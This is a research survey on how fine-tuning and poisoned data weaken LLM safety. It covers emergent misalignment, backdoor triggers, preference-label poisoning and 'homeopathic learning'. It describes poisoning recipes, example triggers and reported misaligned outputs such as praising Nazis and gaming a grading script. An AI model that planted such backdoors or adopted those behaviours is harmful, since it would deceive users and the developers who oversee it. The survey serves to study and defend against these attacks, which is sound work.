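Methods that start from a known fault can't help a developer anticipate an unexpected one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) start from the preference data and predict what a model will learn from it. They apply this method to Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3.

Like Movva and colleagues, they used a sparse autoencoder, but they trained it on a language model's internal activity. They grouped features that respond to related qualities, then grouped pairs of answers by subject. For each group of pairs, they checked whether a quality was more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, and compared the difference with that in the rest of the dataset. They made this comparison because chosen answers tend to be longer, and many features are more common in them simply for that reason.

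The predictions closely matched the actual changes between the SFT and DPO models, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58, partly because a single kind often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The analysis found groups of pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. As it predicted, models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refused fewer harmful requests after DPO on Dolci than before it. Filtering the data helped less consistently than changing the reward:

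new reward = old reward − λ × strength of the unwanted quality

Bhalla and colleagues explain that deleting examples can only stop a model from learning something, while a larger λ can push it further in the opposite direction.

They also tried to stop a model from learning to write questionable fan fiction by deleting the matching DPO pairs, but DPO still made the habit somewhat stronger. The SFT data contained many more similar examples. They suggest that SFT had already taught the habit and that related DPO pairs strengthened it. If so, a developer who examined only the DPO data would have missed the habit's main source.

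*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) applied a similar idea to 200 SFT examples. It fitted a simple equation that predicts from 75 features whether a small Llama model will refuse, then estimated how training on each example would change the equation. Retraining without the examples that mainly affected the wrong features raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. However, the equation is a rough guide to the model's behaviour. It correctly predicted whether the model would refuse a harmful prompt 67% of the time, while always guessing "refuse" would have been right 63% of the time.

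### Tracing output to pretraining documents

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. They searched samples of pretraining text for passages that influenced particular answers, including answers from conversations with an AI assistant. They checked their estimates against a related mathematical quantity, but did not test them by retraining the models.

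Sindlinger and colleagues did retrain, using small models and up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without, for example, the sentences that used a certain grammatical construction. Comparing the two models confirmed that those sentences had taught the construction. They then tested whether influence functions could find the sentences. The text that influence functions ranked highest was relevant on average, but it didn't always contain the construction or fact in question. The experiment didn't cover unsafe behaviour.

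In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, ranked the training examples by their average influence on toxic continuations, removed the highest-ranked ones and trained again from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the examples reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but badly damaged the model's general ability. Longpre and colleagues had achieved a similar reduction by using an ordinary toxicity classifier to remove only about a quarter of a different corpus, though their models were about ten times larger.

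One reason for the poor result is that the highest-ranked documents were often full of punctuation and common words. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted each token's influence on harmless continuations from its influence on toxic ones. They selected about 2% of the tokens and trained the model to make them less likely. This reduced toxicity by a factor of up to ten, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the toxicity, because penalising abusive words would reduce abuse regardless of where the model had learned it.

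The computing time required is another obstacle. Scoring a billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter model took 145 hours on a single modern chip. At that rate, scoring Olmo 3's pretraining data would take about 860,000 chip-hours. A smaller scoring model and other shortcuts would reduce this to about 44,000, which a large developer could manage.

### Why post-training scores can't measure pretraining's share

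A method that ranks only DPO pairs can't measure how much of a behaviour comes from pretraining, because it never considers the pretraining documents. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 37% of the harmful behaviour remained after the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but only 16% remained after they removed the four source models. Both figures depend on which preference data the researchers removed, so neither measures pretraining's share. Even the behaviour that disappeared relied on pretraining, because without it the model couldn't have written a plausible lie.

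Tice and colleagues trained four models with identical SFT and DPO, but the models ended with very different misalignment rates. No method that ranks only post-training examples could explain that difference.

The effects of different training stages also need not add up to 100%. Suppose a model complies with 40% of requests for phishing emails. Removing all phishing emails from pretraining would lower the rate to 4%, and so would removing a group of bad DPO pairs instead. Either change alone would remove 90% of the behaviour, because the model needs both the skill and the willingness to write the emails.

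*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found signs of an interaction between pretraining and fine-tuning data in a small artificial world, where the researchers could vary the pretraining data freely. When a task was hard to learn, the spread of bad behaviour from one domain to others after narrow fine-tuning seemed to depend on whether the pretraining data included that behaviour. Repeating the test on natural language would require pretraining many models on different data mixtures, which the researchers consider too expensive at the scale needed for reliable results.

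## How small amounts of fine-tuning data weaken safety

A hundred harmful examples can undo most of an assistant's safety training, and ordinary harmless data can undo part of it. Bad data from one narrow area, such as insecure code or wrong advice about cars, can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In most of these experiments, researchers apply SFT to a finished assistant, as a company might to adapt one to its own needs.

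### The first results

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two then-current assistants, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They tested both models on 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that received a 5.

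| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. None of the 100 harmful examples appeared in the test, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general.

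Alpaca and Dolly are standard datasets of everyday instructions with answers. A language model generated most of Alpaca, and employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly. Neither dataset is meant to be harmful, but fine-tuning on either one made the models clearly less safe. Larger training updates and smaller batches generally reduced safety more, but extra passes through the data did not always reduce it further.

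After fine-tuning on harmless data, both models became especially willing to help with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these subjects less well, or that the pretraining text may be responsible, but their experiment can't separate these two explanations.

Ordinary filters would not have caught most of the harmful examples. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 21 of the 100 harmful answers and Perspective flagged 17, while GPT-4 gave all 100 the highest harm rating.

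Later work has found the same weakness in newer models and with other kinds of data, including the school mathematics and chemistry examples that eroded refusals in the pretraining experiments. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports it in models that process sound. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings chosen for their closeness to harmful content raised the success rate of attacks from single digits to as much as 87%. The size of the effect varies a lot, however. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless data did only modest damage in its setting, and that moderation tools flagged some examples in these supposedly harmless datasets.

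### Which harmless examples do the damage

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, looked for the examples in Alpaca and Dolly that weaken safety most. Their method resembles the probe that Goodfire used on OLMo 2's preference data:

1. Take 100 harmful requests, each with one answer that complies and one that refuses. Average the model's internal activity over each kind of answer and subtract, which gives a *compliance direction*, v.
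2. Choose the layer of the network where the two kinds of answer are easiest to tell apart.
3. Score each training example by how far its answer would move the model in that direction.

The score is

score = (h(dataset's answer) − h(model's own answer)) · v

where h is the average internal activity over an answer. Generating the model's own answer to every prompt would be slow, so the researchers use the activity at the last token of the prompt instead. Scoring 10,000 examples then takes half an hour on one chip.

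Three models were each fine-tuned twice, once on 10,000 random Alpaca examples and once on the same examples without the 2,000 that scored highest. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After all 10,000 examples | Without the riskiest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9% | 48% | 19% |
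| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 9% | 55% | 17% |

Removing a fifth of the data prevented between 75% and 90% of the increase. The experiment did not include a run with a random fifth removed, so some of the improvement could come from training on less data. But that can't be the main reason, because removing the fifth chosen by a rival method lowered the rate for Llama 3.1 only from 48% to 45%.

The differences between models are also large. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 come from the same developer and are the same size, but the same data did about three times as much damage to Llama 3.1. Qi and colleagues found Alpaca more damaging than Dolly, but here Dolly did more damage, so neither dataset is always safer. Dolly raised Llama 3.1's rate from 9% to 73%, and filtering brought it down to 34%. The Dolly results for the other two models are less reliable because the published table gives both models the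 same three figures for one of the rival methods, which suggests a copying error.

A second experiment fine-tuned models on only 1,000 Alpaca examples at a time. The highest-scoring examples produced average attack success rates of 31% to 52%, compared with 15% to 22% for random ones. Training on the lowest-scoring examples produced rates of 1% or less, which were lower than before any fine-tuning.

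In Dolly, the risky examples tend to be open-ended questions with long answers, such as brainstorming. The safe ones mostly ask the model to classify something or find a fact in a passage. One high-scoring example is a sentimental reflection on parenthood, and one low-scoring example asks whether cats have wings. A model trained on very short answers might also write less that a safety judge could flag, which could explain part of the improvement.

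Some of the risky examples in "harmless" data give mildly bad advice that a stricter reader would have removed. One explains how to fake a fever to get out of school. Llama Guard, an ordinary safety classifier, also found damaging Alpaca examples for Qwen 2.5 about as well as DataShield did, though not for the two Llama models.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

Zhang and colleagues found evidence that a fine-tuned Llama 3 model still recognises harmful requests even when it complies with them. One direction in the model's internal activity separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and another separates complying from refusing. These directions are nearly perpendicular in the middle layers, so activity can shift along one without shifting along the other. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the activity on harmful requests shifted a lot towards compliance but very little towards "harmless",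 and the two kinds of request remained easy to tell apart. This fits the finding in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps.

The refusal step may also be shallow. Later work by Qi and others, cited in *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. In a refusal, these tokens are usually an apology. Answers to everyday instructions rarely start with one, so training on thousands of these answers could make a model less likely to start any answer with an apology, even if no example mentions anything harmful.

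DataShield's measurements partly support this. On harmful requests, training on high-risk data changed the model's predictions most at the start of the answer, while low-risk data changed them very little. But a competing method that examined only the first ten tokens of each training answer was worse at finding the damaging examples. The damage seems to appear in the first few words of the model's answers, but it may come from training on all of a long, compliant answer.

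*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other proposed explanations. Safety may depend on a small number of parameters that fine-tuning easily disturbs. The similarity between the new data and the original safety data may also matter. Models may also be "elastic", tending to return to their pretrained behaviour because they were trained on far more data in pretraining than afterwards. If so, fine-tuning partly uncovers an existing tendency to comply with harmful requests.

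These explanations are compatible, and they suggest that it can be hard for developers to reduce needless refusals without weakening safety. In experiments by Wang, Hu and colleagues, teaching a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse could also make it comply with harmful ones.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that had security holes. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the holes. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

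Rao and colleagues reproduced an earlier result by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice. The model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but a standard test of harmful requests showed no strong effect. This problem differs from the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues measured, and a developer who tested only for compliance with harmful requests could miss it.

Training data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each set. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad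 car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the effect isn't simply a loss of safety training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model, even though no one had given it wrong answers to imitate.

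### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 fine-tuning examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad health advice, or when 75% were insecure code. With 5% bad data, the model showed no misalignment on the standard questions, but an internal feature linked to misalignment had already become more active.

The share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number, as it did for unsafe pictures in image generation. Five percent of 6,000 examples is 300. Paulo and colleagues got the full effect in Olmo 3 by training only on bad advice, with roughly that many examples, though not with about 60. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that good examples counteract the bad ones.

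Other measures show damage at much lower shares. In DATE-LM, adding unsafe conversations that made up less than 1% of the data increased harmful compliance in every comparison. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would contradict their beliefs under pressure to lie. Mixing 1% of bad medical advice into ordinary instructions lowered the honesty score of a Qwen 2.5 model by 25%, but that of a Llama 3.1 model by only 8%. The paper's second test gives reason for caution about small differences, because the Llama model's deception rate was 31% with 30% bad data but 27% with 50%, barely above the 26% with none.

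Fine-tuning can also make a model misaligned only in contexts that resemble the harmful training data, which standard test questions can miss. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they asked for answers in a format that resembled the code examples, 22% of the answers from a model trained on 20% insecure code were misaligned, and some misalignment remained at 5% insecure code.

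Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data can reduce misalignment, but it may not remove it in every context. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment on their questions fell to 0.1%. Dubiński and colleagues found that some models stayed misaligned on prompts resembling the original code data, even after training on 10,000 harmless conversations.

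### Why narrow data has broad effects

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model more like one of the personas, or characters, it learned in pretraining. A malicious character is more likely than a careful one to write insecure code, so making the model more like the malicious character is one way to reduce the loss when training on such code. The model then also picks up that character's other habits.

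A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a careful assistant writes insecure code 5% of the time and a malicious one 90% of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds in favour of the malicious character by 90/5 = 18. Each secure example divides them by 95/10 = 9.5. If s is the share of insecure examples, the malicious character gains overall when

s × log 18 > (1 − s) × log 9.5

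which is true when s is above about 44%. The percentages are invented and training doesn't literally update odds in this way. But the example shows why a few hundred bad examples could be enough on their own and have little effect when good examples heavily outnumber them. It leaves out the possibility that a model learns to play one character for code and another for everything else, as the results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest.

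Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence with a sparse autoencoder. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", became more active in all the misaligned models. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning needs such a representation. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of the answers were misaligned. Blocking a small set of persona-related directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, found that models' internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how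 aligned their answers would be afterwards. These results suggest that the bad examples bring out something the model already represents, which makes it hard to attribute the behaviour to fine-tuning alone.

The persona explanation isn't settled. Another view is that the model responds to the intention the examples imply. In its favour, Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment when the user had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. But Dubiński and colleagues later found some broad misalignment in a newer model, GPT-4.1, when the test prompts resembled those requests. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data, so their results are hard to compare.

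### Doubts about the measurements

Most studies of emergent misalignment use at most a few dozen questions and have a language model judge the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless but odd data. 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned after training on unpopular artistic tastes, and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. A rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence that bad data had any special effect, while the rates of 40% or more that some kinds of bad advice produce are much stronger evidence.

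Differences in answer length can also make good data look more protective than it is. In the experiment by Rao and colleagues, about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to correct a misaligned model and make it immune to further bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the apparent immunity disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths.

Domingues and colleagues used a broader test with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and excluded test items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

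shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now always behaves badly. Harmless answers to the same training prompts produced almost no shift, which is good evidence that the bad answers caused the effect. On average, the models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight standard questions, but their shift for discrimination was 0.18.

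### Larger models

Larger models might be more vulnerable because they learn more from each example. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They found that larger models were significantly more susceptible and picked up harmful behaviour faster, even when only a small share of the data was harmful.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and emergent misalignment. The average shift was 0.57 for a Ministral model with 14 billion parameters, 0.31 for a Llama model with 70 billion and almost zero for a Qwen model with 27 billion. These models differ in much more than size, so comparisons within a family are more useful. The Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters both had a shift of 0.22. In the Qwen3 family, the shift was 0.24 for the model with 8 billion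 parameters and 0.20 for the one with 32 billion.

The two studies measured different things, and Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset. Their fine-tuning method also left an important part of the most resistant model's unusual architecture unchanged, which may explain its score. Larger models may well learn a harmful behaviour from fewer examples without being more likely to extend it to unrelated subjects.

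## How robustness to contaminated data is tested

To test robustness to contaminated data, researchers add a known amount of bad data to a training set and measure how much worse the model becomes. The same bad examples can have very different effects depending on what else is in the training set. Clean data usually reduces the harm or doesn't change it, but in some recent experiments the bad examples had little effect until researchers added clean ones.

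### The basic test

A standard test has four steps:

1. Choose a dataset that is as clean as possible and train a reference model on it.
2. Make contaminated copies of the dataset by adding harmful examples or swapping preference labels. Use several amounts, and keep a record of every change.
3. Train a model on each copy in the same way as the reference model. Repeat each run with several random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the examples.
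4. Measure safety on the contaminated topic and on unrelated ones, and compare the results with those of the reference model.

Without a reference model trained without the contaminated data, a tester would attribute too many unsafe answers to the contamination. In the DATE-LM experiments, for example, most of the unsafe answers appeared even without the added unsafe examples. The test should also include topics unrelated to the contamination, because training on narrow bad examples can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model behaves badly on other topics too.

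Repeated runs matter because the same settings can give very different results. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model three times on the same mixture of 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples. The planted behaviour reached 30% of answers in one run and never appeared in the other two.

If the bad examples share a trigger, such as an odd phrase in the prompt, the tester needs prompts with the trigger, prompts with a similar phrase and prompts with neither. The second kind shows how precisely the model has learned the trigger. The third shows whether an ordinary safety test would detect any effect of the bad examples.

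### What to hold fixed

The amount of bad data is hard to change without changing something else. Suppose a developer has 300 bad examples and 9,700 clean ones, and trains on 100 examples per step. One pass through the data then takes 100 steps.

| Design | Bad examples | Clean examples | Share that is bad | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 | 9,700 | 3% | 100 |
| Twice as many bad examples, same total | 600 | 9,400 | 6% | 100 |
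| Twice as many clean examples | 300 | 19,400 | 1.5% | 197 |
| Twice as many clean examples, but stop after 100 steps | About 150 seen | About 9,850 seen | 1.5% | 100 |
| Bad examples alone | 300, each seen about 33 times | 0 | 100% | 100 |

If the total number of training examples stays the same, every added bad example replaces a clean one, so the model may get worse partly because it has learned less from clean data. If the number of bad examples stays the same, adding clean data makes training longer. Stopping early avoids that, but if the clean data doubled the dataset, the model then sees only about half of the bad examples. Each of these designs changes more than one thing, so a careful study uses several.

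### PoisonBench

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, applied this kind of test to preference data. They trained 21 models with DPO. The models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and are now old, so the results are mostly of historical interest. The benchmark has two tasks:

- In *content injection*, the attacker wants the model to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. A language model worked the name into the chosen answer in 3% of the HH pairs.
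- In *alignment deterioration*, the attacker wants to damage one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The researchers swapped the answers in 5% of the pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each quality separately.

In both tasks, the poisoned prompts end with the trigger "What do you think?" For content injection, the scores are

attack success = mentions with the trigger − mentions by a clean-trained model

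stealth = 1 − |mentions without the trigger − mentions by a clean-trained model|

where "mentions" is the share of answers that contain the name. The scores for the other task use the quality of the answers in the same way.

Most poisoned models behaved almost normally without the trigger. With the trigger, average attack success in content injection ranged from less than 1 percentage point for a Yi model to 82 points for a Qwen model. The attacks on UltraFeedback reduced helpfulness by 21% to 58% but honesty by no more than 12%. Larger models were more vulnerable within the Qwen 2.5 family but less vulnerable within the Yi 1.5 family.

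Some of this apparent robustness came from the choice of trigger. For Tesla, attack success on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was 6 points with "What do you think?" and 94 points with "energy saving mode". An unusual phrase is probably easier to learn because it rarely appears in clean prompts. Ranking models based on one trigger can therefore be misleading.

Testing only the exact trigger can also miss part of the problem. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues added the current year to every prompt and poisoned only examples dated 2024 or 2025. Llama 3's helpfulness score was about 63 for earlier years and 27 for the poisoned years. It was also low for later years, at 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although neither had appeared in training.

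The researchers found that mentions grew exponentially with the share of poisoned data. For Tesla and Llama 3, the fitted line is

log(mentions) = 143.37 × share − 7.41

which gives 0.25% of answers at a share of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. They conclude that even a very small amount of poison can greatly change a model, but for this model their own formula suggests that small amounts did little. They varied the share within one dataset, so the number of poisoned pairs rose along with it, and the experiment can't separate the two.

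*PoisonBench* reports fewer results on safety. When the researchers swapped labels for harmlessness in HH, the harmlessness score of a Llama 2 model fell by 23 points after DPO and by 16 after IPO, the alternative that limits how far a preference pair can move the model. Content injection, which was meant only to add a name to the model's answers, could also make them more harmful. On prompts with the trigger, a judge found the clean Qwen 1.5 model's answer less harmful than HH's chosen answer 63% of the time, but this fell to 30% for the version that promoted Trump.

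### Number or share

It matters whether the number of bad examples or their share of the data determines the damage. If a few hundred documents are enough, an attacker could write them in an afternoon, but controlling 1% of a pretraining corpus as large as Olmo 3's would mean supplying about 59 billion tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, followed by a trigger and a string of random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger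 and normal text otherwise.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The result was the same across three training seeds per model, and when the researchers gave the two smaller models half or twice the usual amount of clean data.

They found the same pattern when fine-tuning for a behaviour more relevant to safety. A Llama 3.1 model learned to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger phrase, while still refusing those with a similar phrase or none. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

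Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, got the opposite result. They told one model to love a subject, such as Catholicism, and had it write short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. Another model trained on the remaining answers became much more likely to name Catholicism when asked for its favourite religion. Doubling the number of poisoned examples from 2,000 to 4,000 made no difference to the effect when their share of the training data stayed at 40%.

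The most important difference is probably the trigger. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the extra clean data never included the trigger, so it didn't train the model to behave normally when the trigger appeared. The comparison by Draganov and colleagues used no trigger, so every clean answer trained the model to respond normally to the same kind of prompt, which counteracted the poison. Among training examples with prompts where the bad behaviour was meant to appear, 100% were poisoned in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, compared with 40% in the comparison by Draganov and colleagues.

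This explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different models and behaviours. An experiment by Clarke and colleagues supports it more directly. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, with or without 30,000 ordinary instructions, and measured misaligned answers to other questions.

| Trigger on the risky examples | Ordinary instructions | Misaligned answers with the trigger | Misaligned answers without it |
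|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Not applicable | 19–25% |
| None | 30,000 | Not applicable | 3–6% |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | 30,000 | 49–54% | 3–5% |

Without a trigger, the clean data nearly returned the model to its original rate of 4.8%, but a model trained with a trigger remained badly misaligned whenever the trigger appeared. This trigger invites bad behaviour, but a meaningless tag also had this effect. After training on 6,000 tagged risky examples and the same clean data, the model gave misaligned answers 39% to 44% of the time with the tag and at most 4% without it.

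The share of poisoned data can still matter when an attack uses a trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier trigger-based attack on preference data that failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. In one of their own experiments, adding more clean data weakened the effect of the poisoned examples once each training step included fewer than one of them on average.

The 250-document result also doesn't show that an attacker could make a finished assistant unsafe with so few documents. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive realistic post-training. When they trained a different model to switch from English to German after a trigger, further training on clean data gradually weakened the switching.

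### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found cases where a model learned the bad behaviour only after they added clean data. They call this *homeopathic learning*, after the mistaken belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. Their finding contradicts an assumption shared by both sides of this dispute, that clean data either weakens the effect of poisoned data or leaves it unchanged.

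Their main experiment builds on *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated text written by another copy of the same model. It works as follows:

1. Tell Qwen3 to answer only in German, and have it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. Keep only answers that consist of whole numbers, so that no training example contains a German word. These are the poisoned examples.
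2. Have the same model continue lists for other users without the instruction about German. These are the clean examples.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on the poisoned examples, with or without the clean ones.
4. Ask it everyday questions in English, both as Michael and as other people.

| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 0% |
| 5,000, trained for as many steps as the mixture below | None | 0% |
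| 100,000 | None | At most 4% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 72% |

In the last row, the model still answered everyone else in English. The second row rules out longer training as the explanation, and the third rules out the larger number of examples. When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was zero with only clean or only poisoned lists and peaked at 59% when 30% were poisoned. A second set of runs gave 37% for the same mixture, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

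The researchers found the same effect with misalignment. The poisoned examples showed an assistant exploiting the way its work would be graded, under a system prompt telling it to care only about passing the grading script. Developers sometimes use such an *inoculation prompt* so that the model links the bad behaviour to the instruction and avoids the behaviour when the instruction is absent. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. Every training set had 970 examples.

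| Training data | Misaligned answers, inoculation prompt | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.3% | Not reported separately |
| 100% poisoned | 6.7% | Not reported separately |
| 20% poisoned | 15.7% | 4.5% |

The mixture included about 194 poisoned examples, a fifth as many as the fully poisoned set, but the model became misaligned more than twice as often. All runs had the same number of steps. The rates come from the point in each run where misalignment under the inoculation prompt was highest, so they are probably somewhat higher than a developer would see at the end of training.

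The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data. The rate was 9.7% when the clean data was general instructions from Alpaca instead of similar tasks, and 6.0% when it was school mathematics. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with Alpaca instructions eliminated the effect.

### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on *ridge regression*, which fits a straight-line formula while penalising large coefficients. In the poisoned data, the task of continuing a list and the name Michael always appear together, so the model can't learn which of them goes with German.

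Suppose the task feature has a strength of 5 and the name a strength of 1, because the task affects much more of the prompt and answer than a name does. The fitted formula is

amount of German = 5 × b₁ + 1 × b₂

and the amount should be 1 for every poisoned example. Many pairs of coefficients achieve this. Using only the name requires b₂ = 1, with a penalty of b₁² + b₂² = 1. Using only the task requires b₁ = 0.2, with a penalty of just 0.04. The cheapest solution is b₁ = 5/26 and b₂ = 1/26, so the task accounts for 96% of the German and the name for 4%. When Michael later asks for a short story, the prompt has the name but not the task, and the model's tendency towards German is only 0.04.

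Clean examples have the task but no German, so they require 5 × b₁ = 0. Only b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1 now fit both kinds of example. The name accounts for all the German, so Michael's story is in German.

With limited data, the fit is less perfect. The share of the trait that the model links to the trigger is then

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how strongly the penalty holds back the task and the trigger. With the values a = 50 and c = 1,500 that the researchers use for illustration, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Other cases are:

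| Poisoned | Clean | Match (q) | Share linked to the trigger (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | Not applicable | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 6% |

The pattern matches the experiments well, although L isn't the rate of German answers. More poison barely helps without clean data, unrelated clean data doesn't help, and no amount of clean data can make up for too little poison.

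Measurements inside the models also fit this account. Training on poisoned lists alone moved the model's internal activity slightly towards German for every name. Training on the mixture moved it about six times as far for Michael and hardly at all for the other names. But the formula doesn't explain why a smaller model, Gemma 3, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data.

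### Why checking a dataset in isolation can fail

A developer who buys a set of conversations might check them by fine-tuning a model on them alone before adding them to the main training data. In the misalignment experiment, the developer would have measured a rate of 6.7%, against 4.3% for the original model, and might reasonably have accepted the data. A model trained on the mixture would then have had a rate of 15.7%, though a test with the ordinary prompt would have shown nothing unusual.

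Reading the data might not help either, because data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model. Clarke and colleagues mixed number lists from a misaligned model with clean ones, and training on the mix led to misaligned answers 15% of the time in one run and 18% in another.

A better check is to train a model on the new data together with the data the developer plans to use, then test it with prompts that include features found only in the new data, such as a supplier's standard greeting or a particular system prompt. The researchers also suggest removing such features before mixing data from different sources, but they haven't tested this. They have found homeopathic learning only in two fairly small language models and an image classifier, and they haven't studied pretraining.

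### Trimming influential preference pairs

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) presents a defence that limits the influence of the preference pairs that would do the most damage if someone had swapped their labels. It does not involve identifying which labels were swapped.

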